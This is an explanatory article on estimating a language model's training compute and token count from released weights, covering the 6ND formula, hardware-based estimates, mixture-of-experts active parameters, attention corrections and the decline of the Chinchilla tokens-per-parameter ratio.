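# Estimating a model's training compute and token count from its released weights

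## What is training compute, and what must be known to calculate it?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute for recent language models ranges from about 10^22 to more than 10^25 FLOP.

Many developers publish a model as a weights-only release, which includes its parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) and a description of the architecture, but not the training data, training code or logs. Anyone can count the parameters, but the count is a poor guide to training compute because training changes the parameters' values, not how many there are.

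The non-profit research institute Ai2 publishes snapshots of its OLMo 2 models from the middle of training, which have the same shape and number of parameters as the finished models but took less computation. *Stage clarifications*, a post by Neelectric on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, lists snapshots of the 7-billion-parameter model with labels from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The finished model was trained on up to 5 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *OLMo 2* page, so it may have taken about 500 times as much computation as the 10-billion-token snapshot. A weights-only release may not include a label giving the token count.

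Researchers who compare training methods need to know training compute, since a better model is weak evidence for a method if it also took ten times the computation. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists estimated compute for every model in its comparison. Regulators use training compute to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls it the most suitable metric currently available for that purpose, partly because it correlates with capability and risk, and the EU AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats compute only as a proxy until direct measures of capability mature. Training compute also matters to export-control analysts. The US AI Diffusion Framework, since withdrawn, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to *Trends in Frontier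 AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025).

### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

During training, a language model receives text and, at each position, predicts a probability for every token that could come next. The loss is the average error of these predictions in nats per token, where a nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm. A loss of 2 nats means that the model gave the correct tokens a geometric average probability of about 14 per cent. The training program adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, then moves to the next batch. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, data and compute grow together, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Much of the interest in compute as a yardstick comes from this regularity.

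Pretraining is training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The stages after it are called post-training and include fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the training program reinforces the ones that score well.

Training text can be counted as unique tokens or as tokens processed, and confusing the two can make a compute estimate badly wrong. Unique tokens are the tokens in the training set, counted once. Tokens processed, written D, include every repeat. One full pass through the set is an epoch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, gives both numbers for a recent weights release: 13.7 trillion unique tokens and 23.8 trillion processed in pretraining, an average of 1.73 epochs. The number of passes varied by source, as Reflection went through its code 2.3 times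 and used only about 70 per cent of its multilingual web text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more extreme case, in which a developer trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. D is then about 10 trillion, and using the dataset's size instead would understate the compute by a factor of 164.

### Six operations per parameter per token

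The standard estimate of training compute needs only the number of training tokens, D, and the number of parameters, N. It is derived from the operations the computer performs for each token.

A language model consists mostly of matrices, which are grids of parameters. To pass a token forward through the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adds the product to a running sum. That is one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the forward pass takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

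The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. It goes through the layers in reverse order and computes two sets of gradients at each one. The gradients for the layer's weights determine the update, and the gradients for its inputs are needed to compute the preceding layer's gradients. Each set requires about as much matrix multiplication as the forward pass did, so *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, puts the backward pass at 4N. The first layer needs only one set because no layer precedes it, so its ratio of backward to forward work is 1:1, according to an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models. This exception hardly matters in a model with dozens of layers.

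Forward and backward together come to 6N per token, and over the whole of training:

C ≈ 6ND

A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. *ÜberWeb* reports this figure for a Llama model of that size. It compares that model with two other 8-billion-parameter models, trained on 1 trillion and 36 trillion tokens, whose totals are 4.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

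Published figures can differ even when N and D are known. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP for another 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about half of the result above. Counting a multiplication and its addition as one operation would explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page counts them as two, to match the way chip makers usually state speed. Readers comparing figures from different papers therefore need to check which convention each paper uses.

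In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, so N should include only the parameters in those parts, called active parameters. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. With the active count, 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for its pretraining. The total count would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than twenty times too high and would wrongly put Beam above the EU threshold.

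The formula also omits attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the context (the stretch of text the model handles at once) gets longer. In the count by Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of attention work to parameter work is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network). The 8-billion-parameter model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has a width of 4,096, so a context of 8,192 tokens makes the ratio one sixth. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts twice as much computation for attention and reports 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model of the same shape, 20 per cent more than the 48.2 billion given by 6N.

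The correction for attention is smaller in larger models because they are wider. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts it at about 6 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B. Beam's developer puts it at 2 per cent for Beam, partly because the model's layers mostly look back over just 512 tokens. The European Commission's own version of the rule compares one twelfth of the context length with the number of parameters instead of the width. Any modern language model would pass that test, so it doesn't identify the models for which attention matters.

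### Chips, time and utilisation

Someone who does not know D can come at the same quantity from the hardware:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum on the chip's data sheet, in FLOP per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that the run puts to useful work. One of the European Commission's examples is a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second per chip, its training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, or 4.0 × 10^23 at 30 per cent.

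A developer may announce the first two terms, and anyone who knows the chip and the number format can find the third on the chip's data sheet. The format matters because halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed. Utilisation is usually a guess. Epoch AI takes 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, and prefers to count operations where it can to avoid this assumption. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20 to 60 per cent.

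Much of the shortfall comes from chips sitting idle while data moves through memory or between machines. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the loss from splitting a model's layers across four groups of chips at roughly 15 to 25 per cent. An ordinary activity meter does not reliably show this idle time, because it can register a chip as busy when the chip is mostly waiting for memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) describes.

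A chip may be unable to reach the peak speed on its data sheet. *LLMQ* (2025) ran one large matrix multiplication, about the easiest workload for such a chip, on an Nvidia L40S and got three quarters of the advertised speed. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) trained a family of open models under a power cap that put the nominal peak out of reach, and recorded 27 to 30 per cent of that peak for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20 to 33 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one.

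Errors also come from miscounting operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them in the backward pass, which raises the work per step from the equivalent of about three forward passes to four. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run whose reported utilisation rose from 26 to 33 per cent after a correction for this recomputation.

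Beam is a useful test because its developer published all the figures needed to calculate its training compute. Pretraining used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, each with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. Utilisation averaged 18 per cent over the steps the chips executed, and only 77 per cent of the elapsed time went into steps that contributed to the final model. The rest went to crashes, restarts, lost progress and other uses of the cluster.

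| Basis of the estimate for Beam's pretraining | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, with the reported 18% and 77% | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, assuming 30% | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Hardware, assuming 50% | 1.3 × 10^25 |

An outsider who knew the chips and the training dates, and made the usual assumption about utilisation, would have overestimated Beam's training compute by a factor of two to four. The highest of these estimates exceeds the EU threshold, although the pretraining run itself was well below it. Beam may be an unusually bad case. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differed by an average factor of 1.4, with considerable spread.

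The close match between the first two rows of the table is weaker confirmation than it looks, because developers generally calculate utilisation from token throughput. They multiply tokens per second by the operations per token, usually about 6N, and divide by the peak speed. Putting that utilisation back into the hardware formula therefore largely recovers 6ND, and a developer who publishes an accurate utilisation, the chips used and the productive time has in effect published the token count. The hardware method is independent of the token count only when the utilisation comes from another source, and it is least precise in that case.

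### The final run and the work before it

Both formulas can be applied to any part of training, so a stated figure for "training compute" may cover quite different amounts of work. Final-run compute counts the operations in the runs that produced the released weights, including post-training. For Beam, it exceeds the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining because it also includes later stages, among them about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 chips.

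Development compute is all the compute used to produce a model, including experiments, failed runs and discarded versions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes much of this. Before the main run, Reflection built a "ladder" of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and tested each proposed architecture or data change by training models up the ladder. It kept a change only if the larger models needed less compute to reach the same loss. It also ran extensive sweeps on the smaller models to choose the settings for the big one. The 23.8 trillion tokens do not include any used in these experiments.

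Some work falls between the two. When a run crashes and restarts from an earlier saved state, the chips repeat steps already done. The lost steps add to the final run's chip-hours but leave nothing in the weights, and a D that counts only the surviving steps excludes them. *Apertus* (2025), which describes the predecessor of Apertus 1.5, reports 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours for its 70-billion-parameter model, and notes that the hours are an underestimate because they omit failures, downtime and the slow early phase.

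The right total depends on the purpose. Final-run compute is the better guide to what a model can do, and Erben and colleagues recommend leaving discarded experiments out of the regulatory count because, they argue, these experiments advance the field in general more than they advance any particular model. But final-run compute would badly mislead an analyst who wants to know how many chips a company needs to build such a model, since a final run that uses little compute may follow a long series of attempts that used a lot.

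## What do the released files show?

A weights-only release supplies only one of the two inputs to 6ND, the parameter count. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, published in July 2024, is a typical example. PaddleNLP's mirror of the download, *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files*, contains four weight files totalling about 15 GB, a configuration file, several tokenizer files, a README, a licence and a use policy.

The weight files hold tensors, which are arrays of numbers. In the common safetensors format, a header at the start of the file lists every tensor's name, shape and number format. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* gives a short program that fetches only this header, so anyone can count a model's parameters without downloading the weights. The total can be too high, because the files may also store numbers that training never changes. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the program counts 137,022,720 numbers,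 but 12,582,912 of them are fixed masks that stop each of the model's 12 layers from using later text to process earlier text. Without the masks, GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters.

File size is a worse guide to parameter count than the header because developers store numbers at different precisions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters take up only 60.8 GiB because most are stored in 4.25 bits each. At the more usual 16 bits, a file of that size would hold about 33 billion.

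The configuration file lists the settings needed to run the model, including some that can't be determined from the tensor shapes. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) reprints the settings for Llama 3.1 8B. They include a maximum context of 131,072 tokens and an "original" context of 8,192, which suggests that Meta first trained the model on shorter sequences and extended the context later. The file does not include the number of training tokens used at either length.

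The tokenizer files define the unit in which D is measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English, against 3.17 for Llama 2. At those rates, 15 trillion Llama 3 tokens of text would be about 18.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens, so token counts for models with different tokenizers are not directly comparable.

The model card is the developer's own description of the model, usually in the README. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* card gives about 15 trillion pretraining tokens and 1.46 million hours on H100 chips. Neither figure can be read from the weights. With compute estimated as 6ND, the two figures imply a utilisation of about 14 per cent, well below the 38 to 43 per cent Meta reports for the 405-billion-parameter model. Training may have been less efficient for the smaller model, or the hours may cover more than pretraining.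 Cards can also be much vaguer than Meta's. For example, OpenAI describes the gpt-oss training data only as "trillions of tokens".

### Counting the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B

The model's first tensor, the input embedding, has one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. The next 32 layers have identical shapes, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention has four matrices, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. Queries use 32 heads (parallel copies of the mechanism) of 128 numbers each, so their matrix is 4,096 × 4,096. Keys and values use only 8 heads, so their matrices are 4,096 × 1,024. The feed-forward part has three matrices that connect the model's width of 4,096 to an inner width of 14,336. The output layer turns the final 4,096 numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

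| Part of Llama 3.1 8B | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
| Attention, one layer | two 4,096 × 4,096, two 4,096 × 1,024 | 41,943,040 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | three 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Normalisation, one layer | two of 4,096 | 8,192 |
| All 32 layers | | 6,979,584,000 |
| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Output layer | 128,256 × 4,096 | 525,336,576 |
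| Total | | 8,030,261,248 |

The parameters total 8.03 billion. At two bytes each, they would occupy 16.1 billion bytes, or 15.0 GiB, which matches the combined size of the four weight files.

### Models that route tokens to experts

Gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model with 36 layers. Each layer has 128 feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks four of them for each token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) lists 24.9 million parameters per expert for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which has the same width of 2,880. If the experts in gpt-oss-120b are the same size, its 36 × 128 experts hold about 114.7 billion parameters, which matches OpenAI's breakdown. Attention adds 0.96 billion, and the input embedding and output layer together add 1.16 billion, for a total of 116.8 billion.

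Each token, though, uses only 4 experts in each of the 36 layers, which together hold 3.6 billion parameters. Attention and the output layer bring the active parameter count to 5.1 billion.

An expert does no arithmetic for a token, in the forward or backward pass, unless the router selects it. Training eventually uses all the experts, but each processes on average 4 in every 128 tokens, so adding up their work over the whole run gives the same compute as using the active parameter count. For gpt-oss-120b, 6N is 31 billion FLOP per token if N is the active parameter count and 701 billion if N is the total.

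DeepSeek's figures also show that a larger model can take less compute per token to train if it uses only some of its parameters for each token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, at about 250 billion FLOP per token. They give 2,448 billion for the 405-billion-parameter Llama, which uses all its parameters for every token.

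### How far the cost per token departs from 6N

The input embedding counts toward the parameter total but not the operation total. The model only looks up one row of it for each token, which Epoch AI and *NITP* (2026), a paper on pretraining methods, both count as zero FLOP. Excluding the embedding lowers the figure for Llama 3.1 8B from 48.2 to 45.0 billion FLOP per token. The output layer has the same shape but does a full matrix multiplication, so it is included.

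In some small models, one matrix serves as both input embedding and output layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, this shared matrix holds about 263 million of the 1.24 billion parameters. The parameter count includes the matrix once and the model multiplies by it once, so nothing needs to be subtracted. Removing it as an "embedding" would undercount the matrix multiplication by about a fifth.

Attention, which 6N omits, adds arithmetic but no parameters. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights coding model, derives the cost in training as

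6 × context length × width × number of layers

FLOP per token. For Llama 3.1 8B with a context of 8,192, that is 6.4 billion.

Published counts of the attention term can differ by a factor of two. Each token in a language model attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so about half of all token pairs in a context are irrelevant. The formulas used in *CWM* and by Kaplan and colleagues exclude these pairs, on the assumption that the software skips them, while other formulas count every pair. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) calls the treatment of attention the most important discrepancy between the published methods, and prefers to count only the necessary half because efficient software computes only that half. Counting every pair reproduces the higher figure in *Format-Aware Fusion*.

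| Count for Llama 3.1 8B | Billion FLOP per token | Compared with 6N |
|---|---|---|
| 6N, all parameters | 48.2 | |
| Without the input embedding | 45.0 | 7% lower |
| Adding attention at 8,192 tokens, necessary half | 51.5 | 7% higher |
| Adding attention at 8,192 tokens, every pair | 57.9 | 20% higher |
| Adding attention at 131,072 tokens, necessary half | 148 | 3.1 times as high |

Developers usually train on long contexts only in a short, late stage, so the last row probably matters much less than it would if Meta had trained the whole model at its maximum context. If 5 per cent of the tokens came in contexts of 131,072 and the rest in contexts of 8,192, the average would be about 56 billion. The true compute may also be lower than these formulas suggest, because Llama 3 blocks attention between separate documents that share a context, and software can skip the blocked pairs. The saving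 depends on the lengths of the documents, which outsiders do not know.

Some designs reduce the attention term. Half of gpt-oss-120b's layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so their attention adds almost no compute. At a context of 8,192 tokens, attention would add about 12 per cent to the model's 31 billion FLOP per token, roughly half of what it would add if every layer attended to the full context.

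The errors are larger in small models, where the output layer and attention account for more of the compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* compares a full count with a shortcut that ignores both, at a context length of 4,096. The shortcut is 40 per cent too low for a model with 0.1 billion parameters, 9 per cent too low at 7.75 billion and 7 per cent too low at 12.6 billion. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports a detailed count of 1.12 times 6ND for Llama 2 7B at the same context length.

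Extra prediction heads also complicate the estimate. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with an added module that predicts one token further ahead, and the download includes this module. DeepSeek therefore gives the size of the download as 685 billion parameters, with 671 billion in the main model. According to DeepSeek's *README WEIGHTS*, the module has 2.4 billion active parameters, including 0.9 billion in an input embedding that it shares with the main model. The other 1.5 billion add about 9 billion FLOP per token, or roughly 4 per cent of the main model's 250 billion. Because the main model runs without such a module, a developer can remove it before release, and outsiders then cannot count its compute from the weights.

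### Pruned, merged and enlarged models

All these counts assume that the model had its present shape throughout training. If the shape changed along the way, the compute is a sum over the stages:

C ≈ 6 × (N₁D₁ + N₂D₂ + …)

with a separate N and D for each stage. The released files show only the last N.

Pruning removes layers or parts of layers from a trained model, usually with some further training to recover lost performance. Suppose a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, cuts it to 4 billion parameters and trains it on another 0.1 trillion tokens. The total training compute is about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. An analyst who knew about all 15.1 trillion tokens but used the final model size would estimate about half of that. One who knew only about the last stage would estimate 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/300 of the total.

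Enlarging a model partway through training makes a compute estimate based on its final size too high. A developer can duplicate some layers to make a model deeper, or copy a feed-forward block several times to create experts, and then continue training. If an 8-billion-parameter model trains on 10 trillion tokens, grows to 12 billion parameters and trains on 1 trillion more, using the final size for all 11 trillion overstates the compute by 43 per cent. Comparing tensors can sometimes reveal the enlargement, because copied layers may still resemble one another if the later training was short.

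Merging combines several trained models into one, often by averaging their parameters. The average of ten fine-tuned copies of a model has the same shape as a single copy, although ten fine-tuning runs went into it. A compute estimate should count the pretraining they share only once.

When a model uses another pretrained model as a component, Epoch AI includes the component's compute in the larger model's total, which requires knowing that the component exists. The developer's documentation may mention the component, but the tensor shapes don't necessarily reveal it. A distilled model's tensor shapes also don't reveal its teacher's compute.

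### What the files leave out

The mirrored release contains no optimiser state and no count of training steps. Developers save the optimiser state during training, normally with a step count, so that they can restart the run after a crash. The optimiser state includes related bookkeeping and, for the widely used training algorithm Adam, two running averages for every parameter. For Llama 3.1 8B, these averages would take up about 64 GB at four bytes per number, four times the size of the released weights, and they aren't needed to run the model.

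The number of tokens processed is the number of training steps multiplied by the batch size in tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists a batch size of 16 million tokens for the 405-billion-parameter model. At that size, 15 trillion tokens would take about 940,000 steps. If the batch size changes during a run, an exact total requires the size at every stage. The released configuration contains neither the step count nor the batch size.

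The release also lacks the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of each update rises and falls during training. Meta's paper gives a peak rate of 3 × 10^-4 for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the download does not include it. The training data is missing too, and on its own it would give only the number of unique tokens.

Even without these items, an outsider can usually estimate the compute per token to within about 20 per cent for a model that kept one shape throughout training, and more closely if the developer states the context lengths. But the shapes and settings place no useful limit on the number of training tokens, the D in 6ND. For example, the three 8-billion-parameter models in *ÜberWeb*'s comparison span a 36-fold range in training tokens.

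## Why does a model's size no longer indicate how many tokens it was trained on?

For a short time after 2022, an outsider could often estimate a model's token count from its parameter count, because some developers followed a published rule relating the two. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) examined how a developer should divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too large is trained on too little text and one that is too small can't make full use of its training text.

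The team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of different sizes at each budget and plotted the final loss against size. Each curve had a clear minimum, which gave the best size for that budget. All three methods implied that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as the budget grows. The projections came to about 20 tokens per parameter, for example 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model.

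DeepMind tested the rule on a model called Chinchilla, which gave the ratio its name. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

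Before Chinchilla, an outsider could guess a large model's token count without knowing its size, because most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens whatever their size. That was 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and 0.5 for the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for all their runs, so the losses they measured partway through were higher than shorter runs would have reached with schedules matched to their length.

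If a developer keeps to 20 tokens per parameter, model size alone determines both the token count, D = 20N, and the training compute, 120N². For an 8-billion-parameter model, the rule gives 160 billion tokens and 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. The rule would have worked reasonably well for models such as Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 family designed to be compute-optimal. For Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, both figures are too low by a factor of 94.

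The ratio was never very precise, either. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) found in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* that models with 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter also came close to the lowest loss for their compute. A developer who wanted only to use training compute efficiently could therefore choose from a wide range of token counts with little increase in loss.

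### Why developers train small models for longer

The Chinchilla ratio minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of running the finished model. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP for every token it reads or writes, so a smaller model is cheaper to use. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added this cost to the calculation. They looked for the model that reaches a given loss with the lowest total of

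6 × N × training tokens + 2 × N × tokens processed in use

In one example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens over its lifetime. A 7-billion-parameter model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text, about 1.24 trillion tokens according to the fitted loss formula they took from the Chinchilla work.

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
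|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.58 trillion | 1.24 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 44 | 177 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^22 | 5.2 × 10^22 |
| Compute for 2 trillion tokens of use (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes 0.7 × 10^22 FLOP more to train but uses 12 billion fewer FLOP on each token it processes after training. This saving makes up for the extra training compute after about 0.6 trillion tokens, and after 2 trillion the model has saved 17 per cent of the total compute. Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than would give the lowest loss for the training compute spent. The name can mislead, since here the "overtrained" model gives the same quality for less total compute once it is used enough.

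The 13-billion-parameter model in this example already has 44 training tokens per parameter, although it is meant to be compute-optimal. The fitted formula comes from the third of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods. At large compute budgets, that method predicts a smaller optimal model than the other two do.

The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP. A model generates text one token at a time, and chips doing this may spend most of their time waiting for memory. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips run at 50 per cent utilisation in training and 1 per cent when generating text. They considered a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects about 5 trillion tokens of use.

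| What the developer minimises | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 30 billion | 1.56 trillion | 52 |
| Training and running compute | 16.4 billion | 3.27 trillion | 199 |
| Training and running cost in dollars | 8.6 billion | 12.1 trillion | 1,410 |

The last option reduces the lifetime cost from $10.8 million to $4.5 million. The 1 per cent assumption is probably too pessimistic for a service that handles many users' requests together, and a higher figure would move the cheapest choice back towards a larger model. Outsiders can't repeat the developer's calculation because all three models have the same loss, and the choice between them depends on a demand forecast and prices that developers don't usually publish.

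Some developers choose a model's size first because it has to fit on a particular device. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M* (June 2026) announces a model with 230 million parameters that writes 42 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer. More parameters would make such a model slower and use more memory, but training it on more tokens would do neither. So the number of tokens depends mainly on how much text and computing power the developer has.

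Developers can also train a whole family of models on the same large set of text, so the smallest model gets far more tokens per parameter than the largest. Alibaba, for example, trained each of its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens.

### Disclosed ratios

The table below gives tokens per parameter for models whose token counts are public. Most of the figures for Llama 3.1, SmolLM3 and Qwen3 come from *ÜberWeb*, whose compute table mislabels Llama 3.1 8B as "Llama-3.2-8B". That table also omits the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and starts at 1.7 billion. The figures for Liquid AI's two smallest models come from the company's announcements.

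| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| DatologyAI 8B | 2026 | 8 billion | 1 trillion | 125 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
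| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2026 | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 350 million | 28 trillion | 80,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 2026 | 230 million | 19 trillion | 83,000 |

The highest ratio is about 4,000 times the Chinchilla ratio. Token counts vary much less than the ratios. From Llama 3.1 8B down, they range from 11 to 36 trillion, while the parameter counts differ by a factor of 35. For recent small models, 10 to 40 trillion tokens is therefore a better guess than any multiple of the parameter count.

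Even disclosed figures need care. Sardana and colleagues give 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2, while *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a comparison of 23 models, gives about 1.8 trillion. It also describes three Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that Mistral made by repeatedly pruning and distilling a 24-billion-parameter model, so no single ratio of tokens to parameters describes their training.

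In mixture-of-experts models, the ratio also depends on which parameters one counts.

| Model (all 2026) | Training tokens | Per total parameter | Per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 47 | 1,000 |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | 43 | 1,300 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 38 trillion | 4,600 | 25,000 |

Beam and Trinity Large look close to compute-optimal by their total size but heavily overtrained by their active size. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from models that use every parameter for every token, so it doesn't settle which count to use. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* model card lists 8.3 billion parameters for the third model, of which 1.5 billion are active.

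### Does overtraining have a limit?

The evidence so far doesn't give a usable upper limit on a model's likely token count based on its size. Size would set such a limit if extra tokens stopped helping, or began to do harm, at some ratio of tokens to parameters.

Gadre and colleagues trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using from 5 to 640 training tokens per parameter. They fitted a scaling law to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute as the five runs together. The prediction was within 0.7 per cent of the actual loss. At a higher ratio of tokens to parameters, a model needs more compute to reach a given loss, but adding compute reduces its loss at about the same rate as at lower ratios.

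Sardana and colleagues went further, training 47 models at ratios of up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, though only their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained beyond 1,000. They also found diminishing returns, and scaling laws fitted to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much the later tokens would help. Both studies tested ratios well below the 80,000 that Liquid AI has since used.

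These experiments measured models straight after pretraining, but developers normally fine-tune a model before people use it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the benefit of longer pretraining survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned snapshots of Ai2's OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token snapshot did up to 3 per cent worse than the 2.3-trillion-token snapshot on an instruction-following test, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions. It performed about as well as a snapshot trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

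Because all the snapshots came from one run, the later ones had also trained at a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, which did more damage to models that had trained longer. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. On four of six tasks, longer pretraining eventually left the fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models worse at predicting ordinary web text, even with the best learning rate for the new task.

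Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the loss is only 2 or 3 per cent. It didn't appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The problem in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500, so the larger model may not have trained for long enough to show it.

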